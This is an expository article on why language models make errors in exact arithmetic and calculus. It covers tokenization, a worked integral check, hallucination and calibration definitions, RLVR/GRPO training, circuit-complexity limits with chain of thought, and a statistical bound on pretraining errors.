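# Hallucination by language models in exact symbolic calculation: causes, benchmarks and reinforcement learning

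## What it means for a language model to hallucinate in an exact calculation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models for arithmetic, algebra and calculus as well as prose, and a model can state a wrong sum or integral as fluently and confidently as a right one. Researchers usually call such an output a hallucination. The usual examples are factual errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for instance, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

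Exact symbolic tasks have answers that follow from fixed rules and that a person or a program can check. Examples include adding long integers, integrating a function and executing a list of moves. A model that never saw a stranger's birthday cannot work it out from the question, but a request to integrate a function contains everything that determines the answer. A wrong answer to an exact symbolic task therefore means that some procedure went wrong, and anyone who knows the rules can find that out.

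### How a model produces an answer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that these probabilities fit a very large collection of text.

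Splitting text into tokens can make exact work harder. A tokenizer may split DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K, and Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds the word contains, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word has only one. Numbers raise a similar problem. Some model families give every digit its own token, while others use chunks of up to three digits. Chunking from the left turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, so the place value of a chunk depends on how long the number is. Chunking from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, the way people place commas. According to the studies reviewed in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), left-to-right chunks lower accuracy in arithmetic and single digits do better. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), however, the only tested model with single-digit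 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the lower scores.

No step in this loop checks whether a result is correct. The program that picks tokens has no access to the rules of calculus and treats correct and incorrect formulas identically. A high probability means that a token fits the preceding text, given the training. For 2 + 2, the most probable token is also the correct answer, because the training text contains the sum many times. The training text almost certainly doesn't contain the product of two given twelve-digit numbers, and a wrong string of digits of the right length looks much like the correct one.

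Models do better when they write out intermediate text first, a practice called chain of thought. Each intermediate token becomes input for the next prediction, so the model can spread a calculation over many small steps instead of producing the result at once. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, got the letter count right by spelling out the word and going through it letter by letter. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no such reasoning added numbers very well but did badly on multiplication, division and exponentiation, and that the reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A chain of thought may also include a check of the result, but the model generates that check token by token too, so it can contain a mistake or falsely report success.

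### One integral, solved and checked

Suppose someone asks a model for the integral of x²e^(Fx) with respect to x, where F is a constant other than zero. The problem comes from Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, a benchmark that alters known problems while keeping the method of solution. Without the F, the answer is the textbook formula e^x(x²−2x+2), leaving out the constant of integration. With the F, the substitution t = Fx leads back to the textbook case: x² becomes t²/F² and dx becomes dt/F, so a factor of 1/F³ comes out in front and the rest is the integral of t²e^t. Putting Fx back in for t gives

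e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³.

Now suppose the model outputs e^(Fx)(x² − 2x + 2)/F instead. This example is made up, but the mistake is an easy one to make. It puts F into the exponent of the textbook formula and divides once by F, which is the right adjustment for the simpler integral of e^(Fx). The result looks like a plausible answer and is correct when F = 1.

Differentiation exposes it. The derivative of a correct integral has to equal the original function everywhere. By the product rule, the derivative of the wrong formula is

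e^(Fx)(x² − 2x + 2) + e^(Fx)(2x − 2)/F,

which at x = 0 comes to 2 − 2/F. The original function is 0 there, and 2 − 2/F is 0 only if F = 1. With F = 2 the derivative is 1 where it should be 0, so the formula is wrong.

The check was easier than the solution. Solving required choosing a substitution and integrating by parts twice (or recalling the textbook formula), while keeping every factor of F in place. Checking required only a mechanical derivative and its value at one point. A mismatch at that point proves the formula wrong, but a match is only weak evidence that it is right. For F = 2, the derivative of the wrong formula simplifies to e^(2x)(x² − x + 1), which equals the original function at x = 1, so someone who tested only that point would have accepted a wrong answer.

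### Errors, hallucinations and expressed doubt

A calculation error is any wrong output on an exact symbolic task, however confidently the model states it. A hallucination is narrower: a wrong output or an invented step that the model presents as correct with no sign of doubt. This is close to the "confident, plausible falsehoods" of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the 2025 paper. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead uses "hallucination" for fluent content that is unsupported, incorrect or inconsistent. It reserves "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without the knowledge to support them and that vary arbitrarily when the question is repeated. "Confabulation" fits calculation badly because a model that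 mishandles the factors of F in the same way every time gives consistently wrong answers, and a test that looks for disagreement between repeated answers would not detect the error.

If the model outputs the wrong formula with a note that the powers of F are uncertain, the result is still a calculation error, but the note warns the reader. This is a calibrated error in a loose sense. Strictly, only a large set of answers can be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Likewise, a model that gives 20% confidence to each of a hundred integrals is well calibrated on them if about twenty are right, even though the other eighty are wrong.

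A well-calibrated model can still err often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model whose answers are all wrong has a calibration error of zero if it assigns each one 0% confidence. If the answers were all right and the model still assigned each one 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate but would have the highest possible calibration error.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", but definitions vary. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum, in which an expression of uncertainty counts and "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be…" is a partial case. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts expressions of high uncertainty. Under either definition, a wrong formula with a warning attached could count as an abstention. For calculation, it helps to distinguish hedged answers from refusals, because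 a hedged answer still gives the reader a formula to check, for example by differentiating a proposed antiderivative.

The integral shows how these cases separate, and how little of the separation survives in an ordinary benchmark score.

| Response to the integral | Final answer | Hallucination? | Score if only the final answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right formula, sound steps | right | no | 1 |
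| Right formula, two sign mistakes that cancel | right | yes, in the steps | 1 |
| Wrong formula, stated plainly | wrong | yes | 0 |
| Wrong formula, marked as doubtful | wrong | no | 0 |
| "I don't know" | none | no | 0 |

The case in the second row could arise in integration by parts, which puts a minus sign in front of the remaining integral at each round. If a model writes a plus in the first round and then also gets the sign of the remaining integral wrong, the two errors cancel and it reaches the correct formula through two false statements.

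Most benchmarks record only the last column. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", which also rewards guessing. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little. The two devoted to mathematics, Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, compare the final answer with a reference solution. A rising score on such a test is good evidence that a model makes fewer calculation errors, but it does not measure how many of the remaining errors came with a warning.

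### Reinforcement learning from checked answers

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a developer can have a program check a model's answers and train the model on the results. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second neural network learns from people's preferences and scores the model's outputs. RLVR replaces this network with a verifier, usually a fixed program that checks whether the output is correct. The model produces answers to a question, the verifier gives each answer a reward, and training makes answers with a high reward more probable. The model before this training is called the base model.

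*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) describes a verifier of this sort for integrals. It draws five random points between −10 and 10, and around each it compares the model's formula with a numerical integration over a short interval. The formula passes if the two differ by no more than 1% at all five points. The wrong formula above, with F = 2, would pass only at points within about 0.01 of x = 1, so its chance of passing at all five is negligible. At first, the verifier also accepted outputs that simply repeated the unsolved integral, which agrees numerically with itself, and Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters to reject them.

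Many RLVR experiments use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate how well the model can be expected to do, so that each answer has something to beat. GRPO drops that network and compares answers to the same question with each other. The model produces a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and answer i gets the advantage

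Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the original experiments a trained network supplied the rewards. In RLVR the reward is commonly 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it is not, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

Take eight answers to the integral, two of them right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The pluses and minuses cancel over the group. (Software that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n gives +1.62 and −0.54; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

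Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other answers. Clipping and a penalty keep the change small. With clipping, once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. The penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

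Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight than a common one. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong produce larger advantages. But if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from comparing them, which is why the difficulty of the training questions matters so much.

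An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so every token in a response receives the same advantage. The response with two cancelling sign mistakes therefore gets +1.73 on every token, including those in the false steps. A response that goes wrong only in its last line gets −0.58 even on the correct steps before it. Shao and colleagues also tried a step reward, in which a second network scores each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores from that point on.

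The formula has no term for expressed doubt, so if one of the six unsuccessful responses had been "I don't know", it would have received the same −0.58 as the five confident wrong formulas.

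## What literature surveys say about the errors and their causes

Some surveys of research on model errors classify wrong calculations as a kind of hallucination, and others classify them as failures of reasoning. This choice affects which causes the surveys consider. Research on hallucination in text began with false or unsupported statements, for which the obvious possible causes are bad training data and missing knowledge.

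### Where a wrong calculation belongs

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, define hallucination as plausible but nonfactual content and divide it into two types. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts or has no support in them. In one of their examples, a model claims that the building of the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, from a text the user supplied, or from the model's own earlier statements. They call the last of these logical inconsistency, and give the example of a model that is solving 2x + 3 = 11, correctly reaches 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gets x = 3.

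This error counts as unfaithful because the answer contradicts the step before it, so the classification depends on the model writing that step down. If the model had answered only "x = 3", the output would contain no contradiction, and the error would be hard to classify unless the solution of an equation counts as a real-world fact. The wrong integral in the previous section is also hard to classify, because it is false but doesn't contradict itself.

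*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition. Every query q has a set F(q) of acceptable responses, and any output outside the set is a hallucination. That includes all calculation errors, whether or not the model shows its steps or expresses doubt. Li and colleagues concede that the definition, taken literally, is too broad, because it also counts a response with the right meaning in an unlisted form. This matters a good deal in calculus, where an antiderivative has many equivalent forms.

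Li and colleagues also treat logical inconsistency as a third main type, alongside factual and faithfulness hallucinations. They describe a "procedural hallucination", in which all the statements are true but the model reached them by flawed reasoning or without support in its training data. The integral with two cancelling sign mistakes comes close to this, but its written steps are false, so it would fit the definition only if the model left those steps out.

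Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, separate hallucination from reasoning and put arithmetic under reasoning. Their discussion of hallucination includes mathematics through benchmarks such as MATH and Omni-MATH, whose scoring encourages guessing. This separates why a calculation goes wrong from why the model gives no warning, two questions that the other schemes mix.

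In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) classify failures by type of reasoning and type of failure. They place counting and arithmetic failures under formal reasoning and call them fundamental, meaning that they stem from the models' design or training and affect many tasks. Hallucination is not one of their categories.

Narrower studies define hallucination in other ways. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) divides errors into five classes. It uses "hallucination" for completely unrelated output and puts wrong arithmetic in a separate class, computational error, which made up 47% of reasoning models' errors. In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Gumaan (2025) considers only tasks such as summarization, question answering and dialogue, and asks whether an output contradicts the assertions in the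 input or goes beyond them. A request to integrate a function contains no assertions, so this test cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Hallucination rates from these works are therefore not comparable with one another.

### Causes at each stage of a model's life

Huang and colleagues sort the causes into data, training and inference (the stage at which a finished model produces answers). The data causes they list are falsehoods that models memorize from the web, gaps in knowledge about rare or recent matters, and new facts introduced during fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers after pretraining. Little of this applies to calculation, because solving 2x + 3 = 11 takes no rare or recent fact.

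Forgotten formulas, which are gaps in knowledge, seem to be a minor source of error. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted a set of errors on mathematics problems and counted 19 misremembered theorems or formulas, against 61 wrong numerical calculations, 39 faulty algebraic operations and 31 miscounts. It also counted 230 logical faults, such as applying an unsuitable theorem.

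The training stage is more relevant. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it answers a question, it also predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. Huang and colleagues compare the resulting buildup of errors to a snowball. In a calculation, a wrong intermediate result carries into the steps that use it, even if the model does those steps correctly. The snowball hypothesis makes the stronger claim that a first mistake makes new mistakes more likely. Mohsin and colleagues write this as an inequality in which the probability of a later error rises by an amount that grows with the length of the output. They support it with findings on long summaries and on questions that combine several facts, but give no measurements for arithmetic.

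According to Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning usually forces a model to complete every response, with no way to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning from human feedback can train it to favor answers that raters like over true ones. Li and colleagues report that models are often well calibrated after pretraining and become overconfident when later training rewards detailed, definite answers.

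At inference, random sampling sometimes picks an improbable token. Raising a setting called temperature makes this happen more often, so the output becomes more varied and more prone to error. Li and colleagues instead emphasize the order of generation: the model fixes each token before the rest of the answer exists, so it cannot check the whole answer for consistency as it goes.

Their numerical example doesn't quite support this point. In it, a program that always takes the most probable token chooses one with probability 0.6 over one with probability 0.4. The next two tokens on the chosen path have probabilities 0.7 and 1, so the path's total probability is 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.42. The rejected path would have continued with certainty, for a total of 0.40, so the program still finds the more probable answer. If the second token on the chosen path had a probability of 0.6, the total would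 be 0.36 and the program would miss the more probable answer, though that answer need not be the correct one.

Li and colleagues also derive hallucination from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, which concern questions that no fixed procedure can settle. Such arguments, covered in the next section, cannot by themselves explain a wrong sum, because the school method for addition always finishes and gives the right result.

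### Counting, addition and multiplication

The survey by Song and colleagues covers calculation far more than the others do. They report that models miscount, including models trained to reason at length, and that models also fail at reordering or replacing characters. They attribute these errors to tokenization, positional encoding (how the network represents the order of tokens) and the make-up of the training data, and think the wording of the question matters less. Fine-tuning and explicit reasoning have helped, but Song and colleagues conclude that models still can't count reliably and may need new architectures to do so.

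Accuracy in arithmetic falls quickly as the numbers grow, most of all in multiplication. Addition gets no separate discussion. Song and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues (2024), who found that the middle digits of a product are especially hard, and Gambardella and colleagues (2024), who found that models do worse on the last digit than on the first.

The product 347 × 628 = 217,916 shows why the second finding is odd. The last digit needs only one multiplication, 7 × 8 = 56, so it is 6. The hundreds digit needs three products (3 × 8, 4 × 2 and 7 × 6), which add up to 74, plus a carry of 5 from the column to the right. The total is 79, so the digit is 9. For the first digit, a rough estimate such as 350 × 630 = 220,500 is enough here. Someone who follows the written method would find the last digit easiest. If the first digit is easier for a model, the model may be estimating the size of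 the result. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that models match surface patterns and do not run an algorithm. The two underlying causes they name are a reliance on rules of thumb and the limited precision of the numbers inside the network.

The remedies they list include training on detailed worked solutions, training on the model's own output, and adding components that do arithmetic by fixed rules. Another is to write numbers backwards. Carries move from right to left while a model writes from left to right, so the first digit it writes can depend on the units digits. For example, the answer to 49,998 + 1 starts with a 4, but the answer to 49,999 + 1 starts with a 5. If the model writes the units first, it can work out each digit of a sum from two digits and a carry. Song and colleagues remark that research on models' own arithmetic abilities is giving way to the use of external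 tools.

In their discussion of word problems, Song and colleagues report that models struggle to assess the reasoning in a worked solution, even though this is arguably easier than producing one. A language model may therefore be unreliable at checking its own work, even when the check is as easy as differentiating a proposed integral.

### The proposed causes as hypotheses

The surveys mostly state these causes without testing them against each other. The right-hand column below lists the observable consequences each cause would have in exact symbolic tasks.

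| Proposed cause | Surveys that name it | What to expect if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization hides letters and the place value of digits | Song and colleagues | Splitting the same number differently changes the error rate |
| Models match patterns and do not follow a procedure | Song and colleagues; Mohsin and colleagues | Accuracy drops on unfamiliar numbers or forms that need the same method |
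| Left-to-right generation commits the model too early | Huang and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Writing the units first, or the steps before the answer, helps |
| A first mistake makes new ones more likely | Huang and colleagues; Mohsin and colleagues | After an error, more steps are wrong even given their own inputs |
| The network's internal numbers lack precision | Song and colleagues | The same network does better on long numbers at higher precision |
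| Random sampling picks improbable tokens | Huang and colleagues; Mohsin and colleagues | Errors fall when the program always takes the most probable token |
| Training or grading rewards answering over admitting doubt | Huang and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Mohsin and colleagues | Models express less doubt than their accuracy warrants |

The last row differs from the others because a reward for answering could explain why a model states a wrong product without expressing doubt, but not why it got the product wrong. The causes could also act together. For example, tokenization could make the digits hard to line up, and a model might fall back on patterns as a result.

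### How much weight the surveys can bear

Song and colleagues draw on about 25 works to describe language models' weakness in counting and basic arithmetic, so the evidence does not come from only one laboratory or one model.

The surveys give no error rates in their pages on arithmetic and do not show how common the errors are. Averaging results across studies would require comparable models, prompts and number lengths. The surveys also set out to collect failures, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some kinds. The number of papers on miscounting reflects researchers' interest as well as how often the error occurs.

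A survey also cannot show how well current systems calculate. Most of the arithmetic studies that Song and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors in small models, calls language models notoriously unreliable at arithmetic but notes that models in commercial use have improved and often use tools for larger calculations. Song and colleagues call for a permanent collection of known failures on which researchers would test each new generation of models.

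Mohsin and colleagues list benchmarks that give no credit for uncertainty and cite two works from 2023 as support. Those works cannot support the whole list, because one of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, appeared only in 2025. The claim itself does agree with what Kalai and colleagues found.

The surveys of hallucination and the survey of reasoning failures rely largely on different studies. Huang and colleagues do not discuss arithmetic in their account of causes. Their clearest overlap with Song and colleagues is the "reversal curse" of Berglund and colleagues (2023), in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". The earlier date of the survey by Huang and colleagues explains part of the difference, but Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 and say little more about arithmetic. Even on a topic that both cover, mathematics problems that have no solution, Li and colleagues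 cite Sun and colleagues, while Song and colleagues cite three other groups. Mohsin and colleagues come closest to connecting the two literatures, citing both the survey by Huang and colleagues and some of the reasoning studies that Song and colleagues use, including the work of Shojaee and colleagues (2025) on puzzles.

Both groups of surveys blame the way models are trained to predict the next token, but the hallucination surveys argue mainly from prose and theory, so their evidence does not confirm that this training causes wrong digits. Their remedies may not carry over to calculation either. Retrieving documents, a standard remedy for false facts, cannot supply the product of two numbers if nobody has written it down. The survey by Song and colleagues covers whether models calculate correctly but not whether they express doubt, so it cannot show how many of the errors were hallucinations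 in the narrow sense.

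## Mathematical arguments about limits on computation and rewards for guessing

Some of the causes in the surveys can be studied with proofs as well as experiments. Researchers can prove that a network of a given shape cannot carry out a particular calculation, or that a scoring rule makes guessing the best policy. Each result holds only under its assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about how well real models meet them.

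### What a model can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer updates the network's representation of every token using information from earlier tokens. It updates all the tokens at once, which makes training on huge collections of text practical. The developer fixes the number of layers in advance, so a longer question gets more parallel computation in the pass that produces the next token, but no more sequential steps.

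Complexity theorists describe such computations as circuits. A circuit consists of gates that each turn several bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least (or at most) k of its inputs are 1. For example, an "at most 3" gate outputs 0 on the input 110011, because four of the bits are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

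Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass of a transformer can only perform computations in TC⁰ if the number of bits in its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This assumption is fairly realistic. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, whose positions can be numbered with 11 bits, and models typically use 16 or 32 bits for each internal number.

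Solving systems of linear equations, an exact symbolic task from school algebra, probably lies outside TC⁰. It is one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so if any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC⁰, this one does, and complexity theorists generally believe that some do. If they are right, no transformer of this type can solve every linear system in one pass, however many parameters it has.

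The result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might solve small instances easily. It also concerns only perfect solutions, so a model could still be right most of the time. Finally, it covers a single pass, which excludes models that read their own earlier output.

Other researchers have varied the assumption about precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precisions far beyond anything practical, so adding more bits is unlikely to remove the limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, instead gave each internal number a constant number of bits and rounded after every operation, as real hardware does. Their transformers stay within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. Such circuits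 can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

### How written steps help

Each move in a long list rearranges five cups in a row. One way to find the final order is to combine neighboring moves in pairs. With 1,024 moves, the first round leaves 512 combined moves, the next leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Doubling the number of moves adds a round, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out. Adding a list of numbers modulo 7 has a shortcut, because the order doesn't matter and the network can count how often each number occurs.

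No such shortcut is known for the cups. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve this problem in one pass if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as is widely conjectured. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows in proportion to the number of pairing rounds. A chain of thought makes the problem easy because the model can write down the order of the cups after each move, so each new line depends only on the previous line and one move.

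Li and colleagues' general theorem is that a transformer with T steps of chain of thought can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In the construction, each written token is the output of one gate. The information attached to each position specifies the next gate's type and which two earlier values are its inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the network writes the result as the next token. That intermediate result is then part of the input and can pass through all the layers again. This also explains an earlier finding they cite, in which writing a row of dots in place of reasoning gave a model more tokens but no intermediate results, and it did no better than a model that answered directly.

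Some problems need a longer chain of thought than others. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little to what a transformer can compute, and under standard conjectures is still too short to solve linear equations. A chain that grows in proportion to the input length helps more with sequential problems.

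Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. On the five-element rearrangements, accuracy without a chain of thought was mostly about 20%, no better than picking a number from 1 to 5 at random. With a chain of thought, networks with few layers learned the task, and even a single layer was enough for repeated squaring (squaring a number repeatedly and keeping the remainder after division by a prime).

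A chain of thought gives a network more information during training as well as more steps. To separate these effects, the experiment included control networks that learned to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back as input. They did worse than the networks with a chain of thought on all three tasks that seem to require serial steps, especially at low depth. This is good evidence that the extra steps themselves matter.

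The theorem shows that suitable network settings exist, but not that training on ordinary text finds them. It also allows a different network for each input length. In the experiments, the researchers designed the correct chain for each task by hand, whereas a language model that answers a question in its own words has to find the right procedure first.

### Why these limits do not explain wrong sums

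Circuits of fixed depth can add numbers of any length, even though a carry may have to travel from the last digit to the first, as in 49,999 + 1. A column produces a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and it passes on an incoming carry if they add up to 9. A column therefore receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. In 49,999 + 1, the units column produces a carry and the next three columns pass it on, so the 4 becomes a 5. A circuit can test all pairs of columns at the same time, without any threshold gates. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of digits.

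Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, worked out how wide a fixed-depth transformer must be for three tasks. They split numbers into tokens of a few digits, as current models do. They define "low precision" as a constant number of bits, as in 4-bit or 8-bit formats, and "standard precision" as a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length, for which 32 bits is a practical stand-in.

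| Task | Width at low precision | Width at standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | n² is enough | a constant is enough |
| Adding many n-digit numbers | no polynomial is enough | a constant is enough |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | no polynomial is enough | n² is enough |

The middle row is hard at low precision because adding a long list of zeros and ones means counting the ones, and an AC⁰ circuit can't determine whether most of the entries are ones. Multiplication has the same problem because the written method ends by adding many partial products. Standard precision removes the difficulty by allowing a single internal number to hold a running total.

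Feng and colleagues tested this on small transformers and on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, an existing language model that they ran at different precisions. Adding two numbers worked adequately at both levels, but adding many numbers and multiplying were less accurate at low precision. The survey by Song and colleagues names limited precision as an underlying cause of arithmetic errors. Feng and colleagues' results support this explanation for multiplication and sums of many numbers but count against it for sums of two numbers.

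Other constructions for addition are small. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With d = 64, that is more than eight million digits. The construction relies on position labels that mark which digits have the same place value, and a general language model doesn't get these labels.

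Small networks can also learn to add from examples. Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 unseen problems. The contest grew out of a test in which two AI coding agents received the same instruction to train such a network. Language models have billions of parameters, but Claude Code's network had 6,080 and Codex's had 1,644, and later entries are much smaller.

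If such a model gets a 10-digit sum wrong, the transformer's design did not make the error unavoidable, so the cause must lie elsewhere, such as in how the tokenizer splits the digits or in what the model learned from its training text. The same is true of multiplying two 12-digit numbers at standard precision, although this requires a wider network. The circuit theorems are more relevant to long lists of moves and large systems of equations, mainly when a model answers without writing out its steps.

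### How small error rates compound

A chain of thought gives a model more steps and also more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each of n steps is wrong with probability p, that the steps are independent and that a single wrong step ruins the answer. The probability of a correct answer is then

(1 − p)^n.

If a model has a probability p = 0.02 of making an error at each step, independently of the other steps, it would solve a problem with n = 15 steps with probability 0.98^15, or about 0.74. At 100 steps, it would succeed only about 13% of the time.

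The formula can hold without full independence between steps. The probability that all the steps are right is the product of each step's probability of being right given that all earlier steps were right, so it is enough for each of these probabilities to equal 1 − p. What happens after the first mistake doesn't affect this product. The snowball hypothesis, that one mistake makes others more likely, therefore neither supports nor contradicts the formula.

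These results depend on p being the same for every problem. Suppose instead that the model never errs on half the problems and has an error rate of 4% per step on the other half. The average is still 2%. At 15 steps the model succeeds on 77% of problems, close to the 74% above, but at 100 steps it succeeds on 51%, compared with 13% when p is the same for every problem. Estimates based on the average error rate per step can therefore make success on long calculations look much less likely than it is.

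The usual reply to the compounding argument is that models can correct themselves. If a model notices and repairs half its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 2% to 1% per step, and success at 15 steps rises from 74% to 86%. The gain depends on how reliably the model checks its work, since it may also change a right step to a wrong one. Mistakes also occasionally cancel, as with the two wrong signs in the integral. In their experiments, Li and colleagues scored a chain as correct only if the network predicted every token correctly, and noted that this understates accuracy because a wrong chain can still lead to the right answer.

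Long chains of thought give some reason to doubt the simple version of the argument. Reasoning models can use 10,000 tokens on one calculation. If every token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatally wrong, only 37% of the answers would be right. A model that does much better at that length must have a lower error rate per token, correct its mistakes or write many tokens that don't affect the answer. The formula is correct as probability theory, but it may not describe a given model. Researchers can test whether it does by recording individual carries in long additions.

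### Why pretraining produces errors

The circuit theorems depend on the transformer's design. Kalai and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied the birthday example, use a statistical argument that applies to any model assigning probabilities to text. They start from the idea that producing a valid response is at least as hard as recognizing one.

They divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and they assume that the training text contains no errors. They then define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are random picks from E, each error being equally likely. The task is to tell which is which. A language model can take this test without further training: it accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues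 prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a response.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model classifies wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own responses have a probability above 1/|E| and how often training responses do.

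The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the Is-It-Valid test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much, which explains the factor 2. Below the threshold, the misclassified items are valid responses to which the model assigns too low a probability. If the model is well calibrated, it generates responses from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. At most |V| of these responses are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid responses account for only a little of this output and the rest must be errors.

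When the model answers questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. If each question has one right answer and 999 wrong ones, and "I don't know" also counts as valid, the ratio is 2/999, or about 0.002. If the model then misclassifies 10% of the Is-It-Valid items and δ is zero, it must give wrong answers at least 19.8% of the time.

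For calculation, though, the bound can be very weak. Suppose a model always narrows the answer down to the right number and one near miss, and gives each a probability of one half. It is wrong half the time. Yet in the Is-It-Valid test it correctly rejects 998 of the 999 wrong answers, so err_iiv is only about 0.0005 and the right-hand side of the inequality is below zero. The theorem still holds, but it gives no useful lower bound on this model's error rate. The wrong integral with a misplaced factor of F is a near miss, so it is harder to reject than a random wrong answer.

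Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make δ small. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. Suppose all probabilities above the threshold are multiplied by some factor, then all probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the average would change as the factor moves away from 1. If δ were not zero, a small adjustment would improve the fit, so training should already have made it. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training reaches a local optimum. As empirical support, they reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

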